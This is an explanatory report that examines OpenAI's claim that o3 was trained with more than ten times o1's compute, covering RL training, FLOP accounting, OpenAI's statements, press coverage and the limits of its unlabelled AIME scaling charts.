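# OpenAI's claim that o3 was trained with ten times the reinforcement learning compute of o1

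## How reasoning models are trained and how their compute is counted

In April 2025 OpenAI said it had trained o3 with more than ten times the compute it had used to train o3's predecessor, the reasoning model o1. It gave no absolute amount for either model.

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, usually measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates training compute, thinks OpenAI's tenfold claim almost certainly refers only to the reasoning stage of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, interpret the claim the same way and cite the increase from o1 to o3 as a sign of how fast developers are scaling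 up that stage.

People who track AI progress want the missing compute figure because the ratio alone doesn't show how much further reasoning training could grow. Suppose the reasoning stage of o1 took 10²² FLOP. Then o3's took 10²³, and OpenAI could make three more tenfold increases before reaching 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest training runs of the time had already passed by Epoch AI's estimate. If o1's stage took 10²⁵ FLOP instead, o3's would already be at 10²⁶, and further growth would have to wait for more hardware.

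The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The limit is an absolute amount, and o1's reinforcement learning compute is unknown, so the tenfold claim does not show whether o3 exceeds the threshold.

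### Pretraining, then reinforcement learning

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of existing text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but reasons unreliably.

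The second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a coding task with tests. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1-preview, the company says that large-scale RL taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, but it does not name the algorithm. The system card that OpenAI published for o3 describes the training in similarly general terms. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was more open about R1, its comparable model of January 2025, and outsiders mostly reason from its recipe. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) one researcher guesses that almost all RL work on language models that year drew on R1 in some way. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* sets out the loop, which runs roughly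 as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of problems, and the model writes several attempts at each one, reasoning included.
2. A checker gives every attempt a reward. Usually a simple rule decides (the final answer matches, the code passes its tests), though sometimes another language model does the grading.
3. The program compares attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are right, each right one ends up at about +1.7 and each wrong one at about −0.6.
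4. The program shifts the weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more probable and those in below-average attempts less so. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far in one go.
5. The updated model writes the next batch of attempts, and the loop repeats, typically thousands of times.

The model trains on its own attempts, so people don't have to write example solutions, but the developer has to use compute to generate the attempts. Some of that compute produces no learning, because when all eight attempts at a problem succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and gives no signal for changing the weights. This is one reason the base model matters so much, since a weak one rarely produces a right answer to reinforce.

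RL compute is the computation used in this second stage, both to generate the attempts and to update the weights. Total training compute is the sum of pretraining compute, RL compute and the compute used in any other training stages. Many developers first fine-tune the base model on written examples of good reasoning, often produced by another reasoning model, and Epoch AI points out that this makes it unclear what "reasoning training" should include. Reasoning training probably added a modest amount of compute in the first reasoning models. A later Epoch AI analysis assumes that o1 most likely took less than 20% more training compute than its non-reasoning counterpart.

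### Counting operations

The standard rules for counting compute come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, a model with N parameters multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum. This forward pass takes two operations per parameter, or 2N FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, it computes gradients for both the parameters and the inputs. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP, and generating D tokens takes about 2ND.

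Reinforcement learning uses compute both to generate attempts and to train on them. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 2ND for generation and 6ND for training, for a total of 8ND when the developer trains on every generated token once.

N here means active parameters, those used to process a given token. Mixture-of-experts models leave most of their parameters unused for each token. DeepSeek's base model V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, so its pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

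In a hypothetical case, a developer pretrains a model with 10 billion active parameters on 1 trillion tokens. It then runs 1,000 rounds of RL, each with 500 problems, 16 attempts per problem and 5,000 tokens per attempt. The model generates 40 million tokens a round and 40 billion in all, compared with the 1 trillion used in pretraining.

| Work | Tokens | Rule | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 trillion | 6ND | 6 × 10²² |
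| Writing the attempts | 40 billion | 2ND | 0.08 × 10²² |
| Training on the attempts | 40 billion | 6ND | 0.24 × 10²² |
| RL in total | 40 billion | 8ND | 0.32 × 10²² |

RL compute is about 5% of pretraining compute here. If the developer multiplies RL compute by ten and leaves pretraining alone, total training compute rises by less than half, from 6.32 × 10²² to 9.2 × 10²² FLOP. "Ten times the compute" is therefore a very different claim about RL compute than about total training compute. The developer could reach ten times the RL compute with more rounds, more attempts, longer attempts, or a larger model, since compute scales with N as well as D, and the ratio alone doesn't show which of these changed.

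The figure of 8 is a convention. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, use 10ND when the algorithm also runs every attempt through a frozen reference copy of the model to measure how far the new weights have drifted. Epoch AI used 6 in a rough estimate for a small Microsoft model, which gives a result a quarter lower than 8 would. For R1, Epoch AI did use 8, but as the sum of 4 for a forward pass with unusually compute-heavy attention and 4 for the backward pass.

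Attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it, takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. The simple rules for counting compute leave it out, which makes little difference for short texts but matters more as the chain of thought grows. Epoch AI estimates that attention takes as much compute as all the parameter arithmetic at around 50,000 tokens of context in Meta's Llama 3 70B, and at only about 5,000 in DeepSeek's V3.

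### From GPU-hours to FLOP

Developers often report GPU-hours instead. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) convert this usage to FLOP by multiplying the number of processors by the running time, the peak speed of each processor, and utilisation, which is the share of that peak the run achieves. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

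Utilisation is the uncertain term. At the 30% that Epoch AI assumes for an RL run by Nvidia, the same 370,000 hours would yield only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI adds that large-scale training tends to reach 30 to 40% but that RL could differ. This is plausible because, in a common arrangement that Khatri and colleagues describe, some processors generate attempts while others update the weights, and either group can end up waiting for the other. When they replaced batch-by-batch generation with a continuous stream, their model reached about the same final performance with less compute, because the processors sat idle less. On H100s at 30% utilisation, the RL stage of the invented case above would take about 3,000 GPU-hours; at 10%, the same arithmetic would take about 9,000.

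The two measures also differ when developers discard attempts. Some drop the groups in which every attempt got the same reward, as Khatri and colleagues do in their recommended recipe. The processors have then spent time generating text that is never used in an update. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives the right formula for that case: 2N times the tokens sampled plus 6N times the tokens trained on. If the developer in the example discarded half of its attempts, RL compute would fall from 3.2 × 10²¹ to 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP. Someone who applied 8ND to the surviving tokens alone would get 1.6 × 10²¹, which leaves out the compute used to generate the discarded attempts. The European Commission includes discarded samples when it counts compute for privately generated training data, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. But it lets developers leave out failed experiments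 and the training of separate reward models, so even an official total may not cover all the compute a lab used.

Number format also affects how many operations a GPU performs in an hour. A processor can work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit ones. Nvidia's run used 8-bit numbers to generate attempts and 16-bit numbers to update weights, so no single peak speed applies to the whole run. The European Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic can halve the GPU-hours without changing the FLOP count.

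Researchers measure reinforcement learning compute in different ways. Khatri and colleagues plot their results against GPU-hours, whereas Shen and colleagues prefer FLOP. They consider running time useful for cost but noisier, because it also depends on the details of each system. Training steps are an imperfect measure too, because each step takes more GPU-hours as the model's attempts grow longer, though *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that steps and GPU-hours led to similar qualitative conclusions in its runs.

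A ratio like OpenAI's can differ substantially depending on whether compute is counted in GPU-hours or FLOP. If GPU-hours rise tenfold while utilisation falls from 30% to 24%, FLOP rise eightfold. With the same tenfold rise in GPU-hours, FLOP rise twentyfold if the developer moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic at constant utilisation. Epoch AI says outsiders don't know how OpenAI measures training compute for its reasoning models.

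### Logarithmic axes, AIME and pass@1

OpenAI has plotted scores against training compute on charts with a logarithmic compute axis. Equal distances on this axis represent equal multiples, so the stretch from 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP is as long as the stretch from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, although the second spans a thousand times as much compute. A straight line means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to the score. If the first tenfold increase lifts a model from 50% to 60%, the next 10 points require another tenfold increase. The line cannot continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%, and Shen and colleagues treat it as the middle part of an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends.

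The score on those charts comes from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong US high-school students that serves as a qualifier for the national olympiad. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can easily mark it. Each exam has 15 problems, so one more right answer raises the score on a single exam by almost 7 percentage points.

Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. A model's answers vary between attempts, so evaluators usually sample several and average the results; Shen and colleagues use 16 per problem in their mathematics tests. Pass@1 excludes gains from combining or choosing among multiple attempts. On the 2024 AIME papers, OpenAI reported 74% for o1 with one attempt per problem, 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000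 attempts. The weights were the same throughout, and the extra points came from inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer. Pass@1 does not limit the length of an attempt, so a model that thinks for longer can still use more inference compute.

### Release dates

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The announcement also reported that the full o1, which was not yet available, scored 74.4% pass@1 on AIME, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview and 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading non-reasoning model at the time. OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024. Later that month it announced o3 and showed early results, but it did not release o3 until 16 April 2025, when it also released the smaller o4-mini and made the tenfold claim. OpenAI has since retired o3.

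## What OpenAI said about the compute behind o3

OpenAI and its staff commented on o3's training compute at least four times between December 2024 and April 2025. Only the two comments from launch day include a ratio, and OpenAI did not define "training compute" in either. All four mention reinforcement learning, which gives some indication of what the term meant.

### The statements in date order

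In its September 2024 post on o1, OpenAI wrote that o1 does better with more RL, which it called "train-time compute", and with more time spent thinking, which it called "test-time compute" (also known as inference compute). So before o3 was public, OpenAI was already using "train-time compute" for the RL stage alone, excluding pretraining. It also wrote that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pretraining, but didn't name them.

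When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, Nat McAleese, one of its researchers, wrote in a thread about the results that o3 was "powered by further scaling up RL beyond o1". This leaves open how much OpenAI scaled up RL and whether o3 started from a new base model. McAleese was more definite about inference, calling o3 "the most expensive model ever at test-time", according to *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

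OpenAI next commented in February 2025, in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. The paper compares o1, a version of o1 specialised for programming contests, and early checkpoints of o3 (copies of the model's weights saved during training). Two neighbouring sentences about a software engineering test describe compute differently. One credits o1's improvement over o1-preview to "additional reinforcement learning compute", while the other says that o3 "was trained with significantly greater compute resources than o1".

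OpenAI may have changed the phrase only to avoid repetition, but "compute resources" is literally broader than "reinforcement learning compute" and could also cover a base model trained with more compute. The phrase is the best support in OpenAI's statements for the view that the company meant total training compute. The rest of the paper suggests that it meant RL compute. OpenAI attributes o3's higher rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, to "further RL training", and the paper's conclusion credits RL compute and test-time compute for the progress of the whole series.

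OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 with a launch post, *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025). Under the heading "Continuing to scale reinforcement learning", OpenAI says that more compute improves performance in RL, as it did in GPT-series pretraining. It then says that by retracing this path, "this time in RL", it has pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" and still sees clear gains.

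OpenAI does not name a baseline in that sentence. It mentions o1 only in the next one, where it claims that o3 performs better than o1 in ChatGPT at equal latency and cost. If o3 needed ten times as much inference compute for every question, it could hardly beat o1 at equal cost. OpenAI also expected o3 to be cheaper than o1 for most real-world uses. The extra order of magnitude in "inference-time reasoning" therefore more plausibly describes how far OpenAI had extended the model's maximum thinking time.

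The tenfold increases in RL compute and thinking time may also overlap. The model generates its own attempts during RL, so letting it think ten times as long on the same number of attempts takes at least ten times the RL compute. A developer could therefore reach both figures just by letting the model think longer, without adding any training problems. OpenAI did not say whether it had done this.

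According to Coconote's *OpenAI's New AI Models Overview*, a machine-made transcript, a presenter said in a livestream the same day that OpenAI had put in "more than 10 times the training compute of o1 to produce o3". The presenter added that performance on tests like AIME had kept improving as OpenAI scaled up compute. A colleague replied that OpenAI was retracing its steps through the GPT series, where pretraining had scaled predictably, and now wanted to show that RL would bring similar gains "as we put in more RL compute".

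Even on launch day, OpenAI did not present compute as the only cause of the improvement. Earlier in the stream, one of the two hosts, either OpenAI's president Greg Brockman or its research head Mark Chen, had said that "continued algorithmic advances in our RL paradigm" powered the new models, before mentioning scaling at training time and test time.

### How far to trust the transcript

The transcript has no speaker labels and many errors. It has "Amy" for AIME, "Sweetbench" for SWE-bench, and "commentary gains" for what were presumably "commensurate gains" from RL compute. A misheard number would not be surprising either.

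The factor of 10 is still well supported. VentureBeat's report on the same presentation also says "over 10 times the training compute", and "an order of magnitude" in the launch post means the same. VentureBeat's quotations from Brockman match the transcript almost word for word. Other coverage is less exact. Buntz (2025), in *OpenAI releases o3, a model that tops 99% of human competitors*, has Brockman predicting "another step forward", while VentureBeat and the transcript both have him saying that today would be "one of those days". Buntz does not report the compute ratio.

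VentureBeat attributes the figure jointly to two researchers, Wenda and Ananya. Buntz gives their surnames as Li and Kumar, but OpenAI's contributor list has a Wenda Zhou and no Wenda Li. According to the transcript, one works on RL systems and the other on algorithms for the new models. They were well placed to know how much compute the RL stage took, and people in those jobs might well say "training" when they mean only the part they work on.

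The presenters stated the ratio aloud, and the colleague's reply connected the chart with RL compute, but nobody on stage said which computation OpenAI had counted or in what unit. In Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, the data analyst Josh You slightly overstates this gap by writing that the presenters "did not verbally clarify any details beyond what is shown in the graph".

### What "training compute" could mean

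There are three main candidates:

- **RL compute of the final run.** OpenAI counted only the reinforcement learning that produced o3 itself.
- **Total training compute.** OpenAI counted pretraining as well, along with every other stage that went into the finished model.
- **All RL work on the project.** OpenAI counted the final run plus experiments, failed runs and abandoned versions.

The difference between them is large. Suppose a developer used 100 units of compute to pretrain a base model. To build its first reasoning model, it used another 20 units on the final RL run and 40 on RL experiments. The final run's share of pretraining compute is about the same as Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1. The developer then builds a second reasoning model from the same base model and announces that it used ten times the training compute of the first.

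| What the developer counted | First model | Second model | Growth of the final RL run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL compute of the final run | 20 | 200 | 10 times |
| Total training compute | 120 | 1,200 | 55 times |
| All RL work, experiments included | 60 | 600 | 3 times if the final run is a tenth of the work, 15 times if it is half |

The RL compute of the final run is by far the most likely meaning. This reading fits OpenAI's use of "train-time compute" since September 2024, the heading and wording of the launch post, and the colleague's reply on the livestream. You reaches the same conclusion from the chart, because the earliest version of o1 shown there already scores around 25% on AIME, which would be unlikely if the axis showed total training compute.

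The main reason to think OpenAI meant total training compute is the wording. Without context, "the training compute of o1" would mean all the compute used to train o1. But then OpenAI must have increased RL compute far more than tenfold, as in the example, or used a base model that took much more compute to train. Either would have been worth announcing, and OpenAI mentions neither in the launch post.

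The tenfold figure probably doesn't cover all of OpenAI's RL work. The presenter went straight from the figure to a chart of scores against compute, and failed experiments contribute nothing to the finished model's score. The livestream gives some support to the broader reading, because the presenter was talking about effort, "a lot of hard work by lots and lots of people", and people use "put in" to describe a project's budget. The distinction matters for cost. Epoch AI warns that developing a reasoning model might take far more compute than the main run, because a lab may have to try many problem sets, reward models and techniques in parallel. If the final run grew tenfold, that overhead could have grown by more or less than that.

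Some smaller training stages might also count toward RL compute. OpenAI says that it completely rebuilt its safety training data for o3 and o4-mini, and that it used RL to train both models to use tools. Tool-use training belongs to RL compute on any sensible definition. It is unclear whether OpenAI also counts safety training, though such stages are probably small next to the main RL run.

Each of the three quantities could be measured in FLOP or in GPU-hours, and the two might have grown by different factors because o3 uses tools. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, o3 interacted with its container (an isolated virtual machine for running code) an average of 37 times per problem and sometimes more than 100 times, according to the livestream. If o3 worked like this during training, some processors may have sat idle while programs ran, which would have increased GPU-hours by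 more than FLOP.

Tool use may not have been new to the training. A host on the livestream said that OpenAI had not trained its previous reasoning models to use tools. But in the February paper, OpenAI describes o1 as "trained to use external tools", especially for writing and running code. The host may have meant the full set of ChatGPT tools, including web search and image manipulation.

The multiple is also approximate. "More than 10 times" sets a minimum, and people use "an order of magnitude" for anything from about 5 to 20. From the chart, You reads a factor of ten. The natural conclusion is a multiple near ten, but OpenAI's words fit 12 or 15 equally well.

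### Which o3, and which o1

"o3" refers to at least two different models. OpenAI invited the ARC Prize Foundation to test an early version for the December announcement. The foundation is a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, which consist of puzzles that are easy for humans and hard for AI systems. On the day of the April release, the foundation wrote in a note added to its December post, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, that OpenAI had confirmed the released version "is not the same as the one we tested". The foundation now calls the December version o3-preview.

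Six days later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) described the released o3 as a different model from the preview, one that takes images as well as text and that OpenAI had fine-tuned for chat and products. Users can't give it as much test-time compute as the preview had. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI.

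The Decoder, an AI news site, reported two further differences, a new architecture and a smaller model overall. ARC Prize's list includes neither, so they deserve less confidence. If the model was smaller, OpenAI would have had to process more tokens to reach ten times o1's RL compute, because a model with fewer active parameters uses less compute per token.

In April, one of the presenters warned viewers that the released o3 was "not as benchmark optimized" as the model behind the December numbers, because OpenAI had worked on cost and general usefulness, and that there might be "small disparities" in both directions. On ARC-AGI-1 the disparity was large. The December preview scored 76% at its low-compute setting and 88% with 172 times as much compute, while the released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, the released model answered too few tasks for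 ARC Prize to report a reliable score.

None of this shows that the released o3 was trained with less compute than the preview. The "low compute" and "high compute" labels refer only to inference compute, and the preview was trained on much of the benchmark's data. ARC Prize reports nothing about either model's training compute.

OpenAI's statements therefore do not all describe the same model. McAleese was writing about the preview. The February paper uses an early checkpoint for its Codeforces result, a rating of 2724. OpenAI had shown a rating of about 2727 in its December livestream, according to Coconote's transcript, *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*. The checkpoint was probably the preview or a very similar model. OpenAI used a later version of o3, with "additional fresher training data", for problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest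 for school students.

The launch-day ratio most naturally refers to the model that OpenAI released that day, and You takes the end of the chart to be "the final version of o3". But OpenAI hasn't said how that model is related to the preview. It may have continued training the preview, in which case the tenfold figure would presumably include the compute used by December. Or it may have started a new RL run, perhaps from a different base model. The final o3's RL compute would then exclude the preview's run, which would count only towards a total for all RL work on the project. Comparing the preview's December scores with the April ratio combines results from one model with a compute figure for another.

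The baseline is less of a problem, though it is slightly ambiguous. The presenter said "o1", and the obvious reading is the full model. The ratio would be higher if the comparison were with o1-preview, because the February paper shows that OpenAI applied more RL compute to get from o1-preview to o1. o3-pro, which OpenAI released in June 2025, doesn't complicate the claim much. OpenAI describes it as a version of o3 designed to think longer, which suggests extra inference compute and no new large training run.

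### How the press restated the claim

Journalists changed the claim in small ways from the start. In December 2024, The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* presented McAleese's remark as an explanation of "why o3 performs so much better than o1", which is somewhat stronger than the original "powered by". The article also places train-time compute "during the initial training", which a reader could easily take to mean pretraining, the one stage that OpenAI's term excludes.

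On launch day, VentureBeat applied the tenfold figure to "the new models" and compared them with "previous versions". OpenAI had given a ratio only for o3 against o1, not for o4-mini, the smaller model that replaced o3-mini. The mistake is understandable, since the presenter had referred to "these models" before giving the number for o3.

The change from "training compute" to RL compute came with You's analysis for Epoch AI. He presents it as an inference, writing that OpenAI's figure is "almost certainly referring to reasoning training compute". But he omits that qualification in his introduction, where he asks what happens if reasoning training keeps growing tenfold every few months, "in line with the jump from o1 to o3". He also drops the "more than" from "more than 10 times".

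*Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, The Decoder's summary of You's article, attributes the inference to OpenAI. It writes that "OpenAI says" it trained o3 with "ten times as much reasoning compute as o1". Two sentences later, it explains that Epoch AI believes the numbers refer to the second training phase, so a careful reader can work out who claimed what. But a reader who quotes only the opening sentence will credit OpenAI with a statement it never made in those words. Khatri and colleagues also treat the step from o1 to o3 as a tenfold increase in RL compute, and they brought this reading into the technical literature on RL scaling.

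## What the unlabelled charts do and do not show

OpenAI has published two charts that plot AIME scores against training compute. It released the first with the o1 announcement in September 2024 and showed the second on the o3 livestream in April 2025. Both have a logarithmic compute axis without numbers, so a reader can work out ratios of compute but not absolute amounts.

### The two charts

The September chart has two panels of dots, which plot o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME against training compute on the left and inference compute on the right. In the caption, OpenAI claims only that performance "smoothly improves" with both. The percentages people quote from the chart come from *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), by Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford. Ord reads the left panel as a rise from about 33% to 66% over a hundredfold increase in training compute,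 and the right panel as a rise from roughly 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in inference compute.

These are readings by eye. A reader can work out a ratio from a logarithmic axis without numbers if it still has tick marks. The ticks for 1, 2, 3 and so on get closer together towards 10, and then the pattern repeats. The gap from 1 to 2 is more than six times as wide as the gap from 9 to 10, so it is easy to see where each tenfold step begins. Ord doesn't explain how he measured the span, but this is the obvious way to do it.

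The April chart plots o1 and o3 on the same axis. Ord reads it as showing accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of training compute, three for o1 and one more for o3. Epoch AI's reading is almost identical, with the first version of o1 scoring around 25% and using four orders of magnitude less training compute than o3. Ord adds that the April chart uses a different version of AIME, so scores on the two charts may not be exactly comparable.

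The slopes follow directly:

- September: (66 − 33) / 2 = 16.5 points per tenfold increase.
- April: (88 − 26) / 4 = 15.5 points per tenfold increase.

That is about 16 points on each chart, or between two and three more problems on a 15-problem exam. If every reading could be off by 2 points either way, the September slope would lie between 14.5 and 18.5 and the April slope between 14.5 and 16.5. The similar slopes are weaker confirmation than they look, because both charts include o1's training and may partly show the same data.

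The last dot in the September panel is at about 66%, but OpenAI reported 74.4% for the full o1 in the same post. OpenAI tested o1 at its highest inference setting unless it stated otherwise, so it may have given the model less thinking time for the training panel. Or training may have continued after the last dot, in which case the missing 8 points would correspond to about three times as much compute at the September slope. The last September dot may therefore not be the same model as the last o1 dot in April, so joining the two charts end to end is not justified.

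Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an earlier essay by Ord, also points out that a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis looks better than it is. On an ordinary axis, all of o1's dots would fit into the first tenth of the April chart. If the dots lie on a straight line on the logarithmic chart, the score would reach about 73% within that tenth and gain only another 15 points or so over the remaining nine tenths. The essay also notes that running a model many times and keeping the best answer tends to produce nearly straight lines between 20% and 80%. A straight middle section is therefore weak evidence of how good the training method is.

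Ord's preprint of November 2025 reproduces a version of the September chart with numbers on it, which confirm that both panels span a factor of 100. But the numbers are multiples of a starting amount that OpenAI does not give. Ord had already published the same readings in October in the web version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, which doesn't include the numbered chart.

The origin of the relabelled chart is a little unclear. Ord credits it to "OpenAI (2025)", but his reference list has only two OpenAI items from that year, the launch posts for o3 and GPT-5. The most likely source is *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI's paper of February 2025. It includes a figure showing how extra RL training and extra test-time compute improve results in competition mathematics, and OpenAI calls the first quantity "reinforcement learning (RL) compute" in the text beside it. If this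 is the same chart, OpenAI itself has identified the September training axis as RL compute.

### Why the unit cannot be recovered

A straight line on either chart has the equation

accuracy = a + b log₁₀(C)

where C is training compute, b is the slope in points per tenfold increase, and a is the accuracy at one unit of compute. Now suppose the true compute at every dot is k times larger, so that C becomes C′ = kC. Since log₁₀(C) = log₁₀(C′) − log₁₀(k), the equation turns into

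accuracy = (a − b log₁₀(k)) + b log₁₀(C′)

The slope b stays the same, and only the constant a changes. The dots and the line through them look exactly the same.

For example, suppose the first September dot took 10²⁰ FLOP. Then 33 = a + 16.5 × 20, so a is −297, and the last dot took 10²² FLOP. If the first dot took 10²³ FLOP instead, a is −346.5 and the last dot took 10²⁵. Both lines rise from 33% to 66% over a hundredfold increase. Without numbers on the axis, nobody can tell them apart, although one implies a thousand times as much compute as the other.

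To choose between them, an outsider would need the score at one known amount of compute. The base model's score before any reinforcement learning can't be used, because its RL compute is zero and a logarithmic axis has no zero. The straight line also can't continue that far. On the September slope, it would fall to GPT-4o's 9.3% at about 1/27 of the first dot's compute and to 0% at 1/100, and below that it would be negative.

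A curve with a more realistic shape doesn't help either. Khatri and colleagues fit reinforcement learning results with an S-curve, which *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* writes in essentially this form:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, B controls the steepness, and M is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. Multiplying every C by k also multiplies M by k and leaves R₀, A and B unchanged. More generally, multiplying compute by a constant shifts any curve sideways on a logarithmic axis, and readers cannot see the shift if the axis has no numbers.

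This argument assumes that the same factor converts GPU-hours to FLOP for every dot. If OpenAI changed its number format or utilisation between o1 and o3, the ratio between the two models' compute would be different in FLOP than in GPU-hours.

### Whether the axis could show total training compute

If OpenAI had included pretraining, it would have added the same large amount of compute to every dot that shared a base model. On a logarithmic axis, this would have squeezed those dots together, whereas multiplying their compute by a constant would have left their spacing unchanged. The spread of the dots is therefore evidence about whether OpenAI counted pretraining.

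Epoch AI argues that the axis shows RL compute, partly because the first version of o1 would be unlikely to score 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's total compute. It adds that if the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with very incomplete pretraining, which would be odd.

A short calculation makes the case stronger. Assume that the axis does show total training compute and that all the dots share one base model:

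1. Let P be the pretraining compute of the base model. Every dot's total is P plus some RL compute, so the first dot's total is at least P.
2. The total for o3 is 10,000 times the first dot's total, so it is at least 10,000 × P. Pretraining would then be at most one ten-thousandth of o3's total.
3. Ord puts pretraining at around 10²⁵ FLOP, citing Epoch AI's data. The total for o3 would be at least 10²⁹ FLOP.

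No known training run comes near 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI put the total training compute of the largest runs at more than 10²⁶ FLOP in spring 2025, growing about fourfold per year. At that pace, a thousandfold increase would take five years. Epoch AI also estimates that the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP DeepSeek used to train V3 cost about $6 million. At the same price, 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $200 billion.

OpenAI hasn't published the pretraining compute of its base model, so the figure of 10²⁵ FLOP could be wrong. With a base model of 10²⁴ FLOP, o3's total would still be at least 10²⁸. The total would be as low as 10²⁶ only if the base model took no more than 10²² FLOP, about 1/300 of V3's pretraining.

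The squeezing effect gives a second check that doesn't depend on the size of the base model. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training added about 20% to the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-R1's base model. If the share was similar for o1, all of o1's dots would lie within a factor of 1.2 of each other on a total-compute axis, less than a tenth of one tenfold step. On the April chart, they cover three tenfold steps. The share for o1 may have been larger, but to cover that range on a total-compute axis, o1's RL compute would have to be at least 999 times its pretraining compute.

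The calculation relies on a shared base model. A chart could properly use total compute if it showed a series of models of increasing size, which developers sometimes train to see how performance scales, but the April chart doesn't fit that description well. OpenAI labels the dots as o1, and its description of the September chart refers to accuracy "during training", which suggests one model at successive stages. The smallest model in such a series would also have had to solve about a quarter of the AIME problems with a ten-thousandth of o3's total compute, whereas GPT-4o solved only about a tenth.

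The same bound applies to any other computation that all the dots share. If OpenAI first fine-tuned the base model on written examples of reasoning and counted that stage too, it could make up at most one ten-thousandth of o3's figure. So the axis almost certainly shows RL compute, with little or nothing else included.

### One more tenfold increase

According to Coconote's transcript of the livestream, a presenter joked during a discussion of o4 that if you "just draw the line" you get 110%. Extending the chart's line does give impossible scores. If another tenfold increase in RL compute added 15.5 points, the score would rise from 88% to 103.5%. The line would cross 100% at slightly less than six times o3's RL compute and reach 110% at about 26 times.

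A common way to avoid impossible scores is to draw the straight line in log-odds. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so a score of 88% gives odds of 0.88 / 0.12, or about 7.3. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and they can grow without limit while the score stays below 100%.

The April chart starts at 26%, or odds of about 0.35. The odds grow to 7.3 over four tenfold increases, a factor of about 21 overall and about 2.14 for each increase. At that rate, one more tenfold increase would take the odds to 15.7, which is a score of 94%. The September readings give a similar factor of about 2.0 per tenfold increase.

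| Training compute, first April dot = 1 | Straight line in accuracy | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 10 | 41.5% | 43% |
| 100 | 57% | 62% |
| 1,000 (o1) | 72.5% | 77% |
| 10,000 (o3) | 88% | 88% |
| 100,000 | 103.5% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 119% | 97% |

Only the first and last values inside the chart's range, 26% and 88%, were read from the chart, and the rest were calculated. Between those two values, the lines never differ by more than about 5.5 percentage points, which is less than one problem on a 15-problem exam. After one more tenfold increase, they differ by almost 10 percentage points. Dots that fit one line fairly well will probably fit the other too, so the chart is a poor guide to which line to extend.

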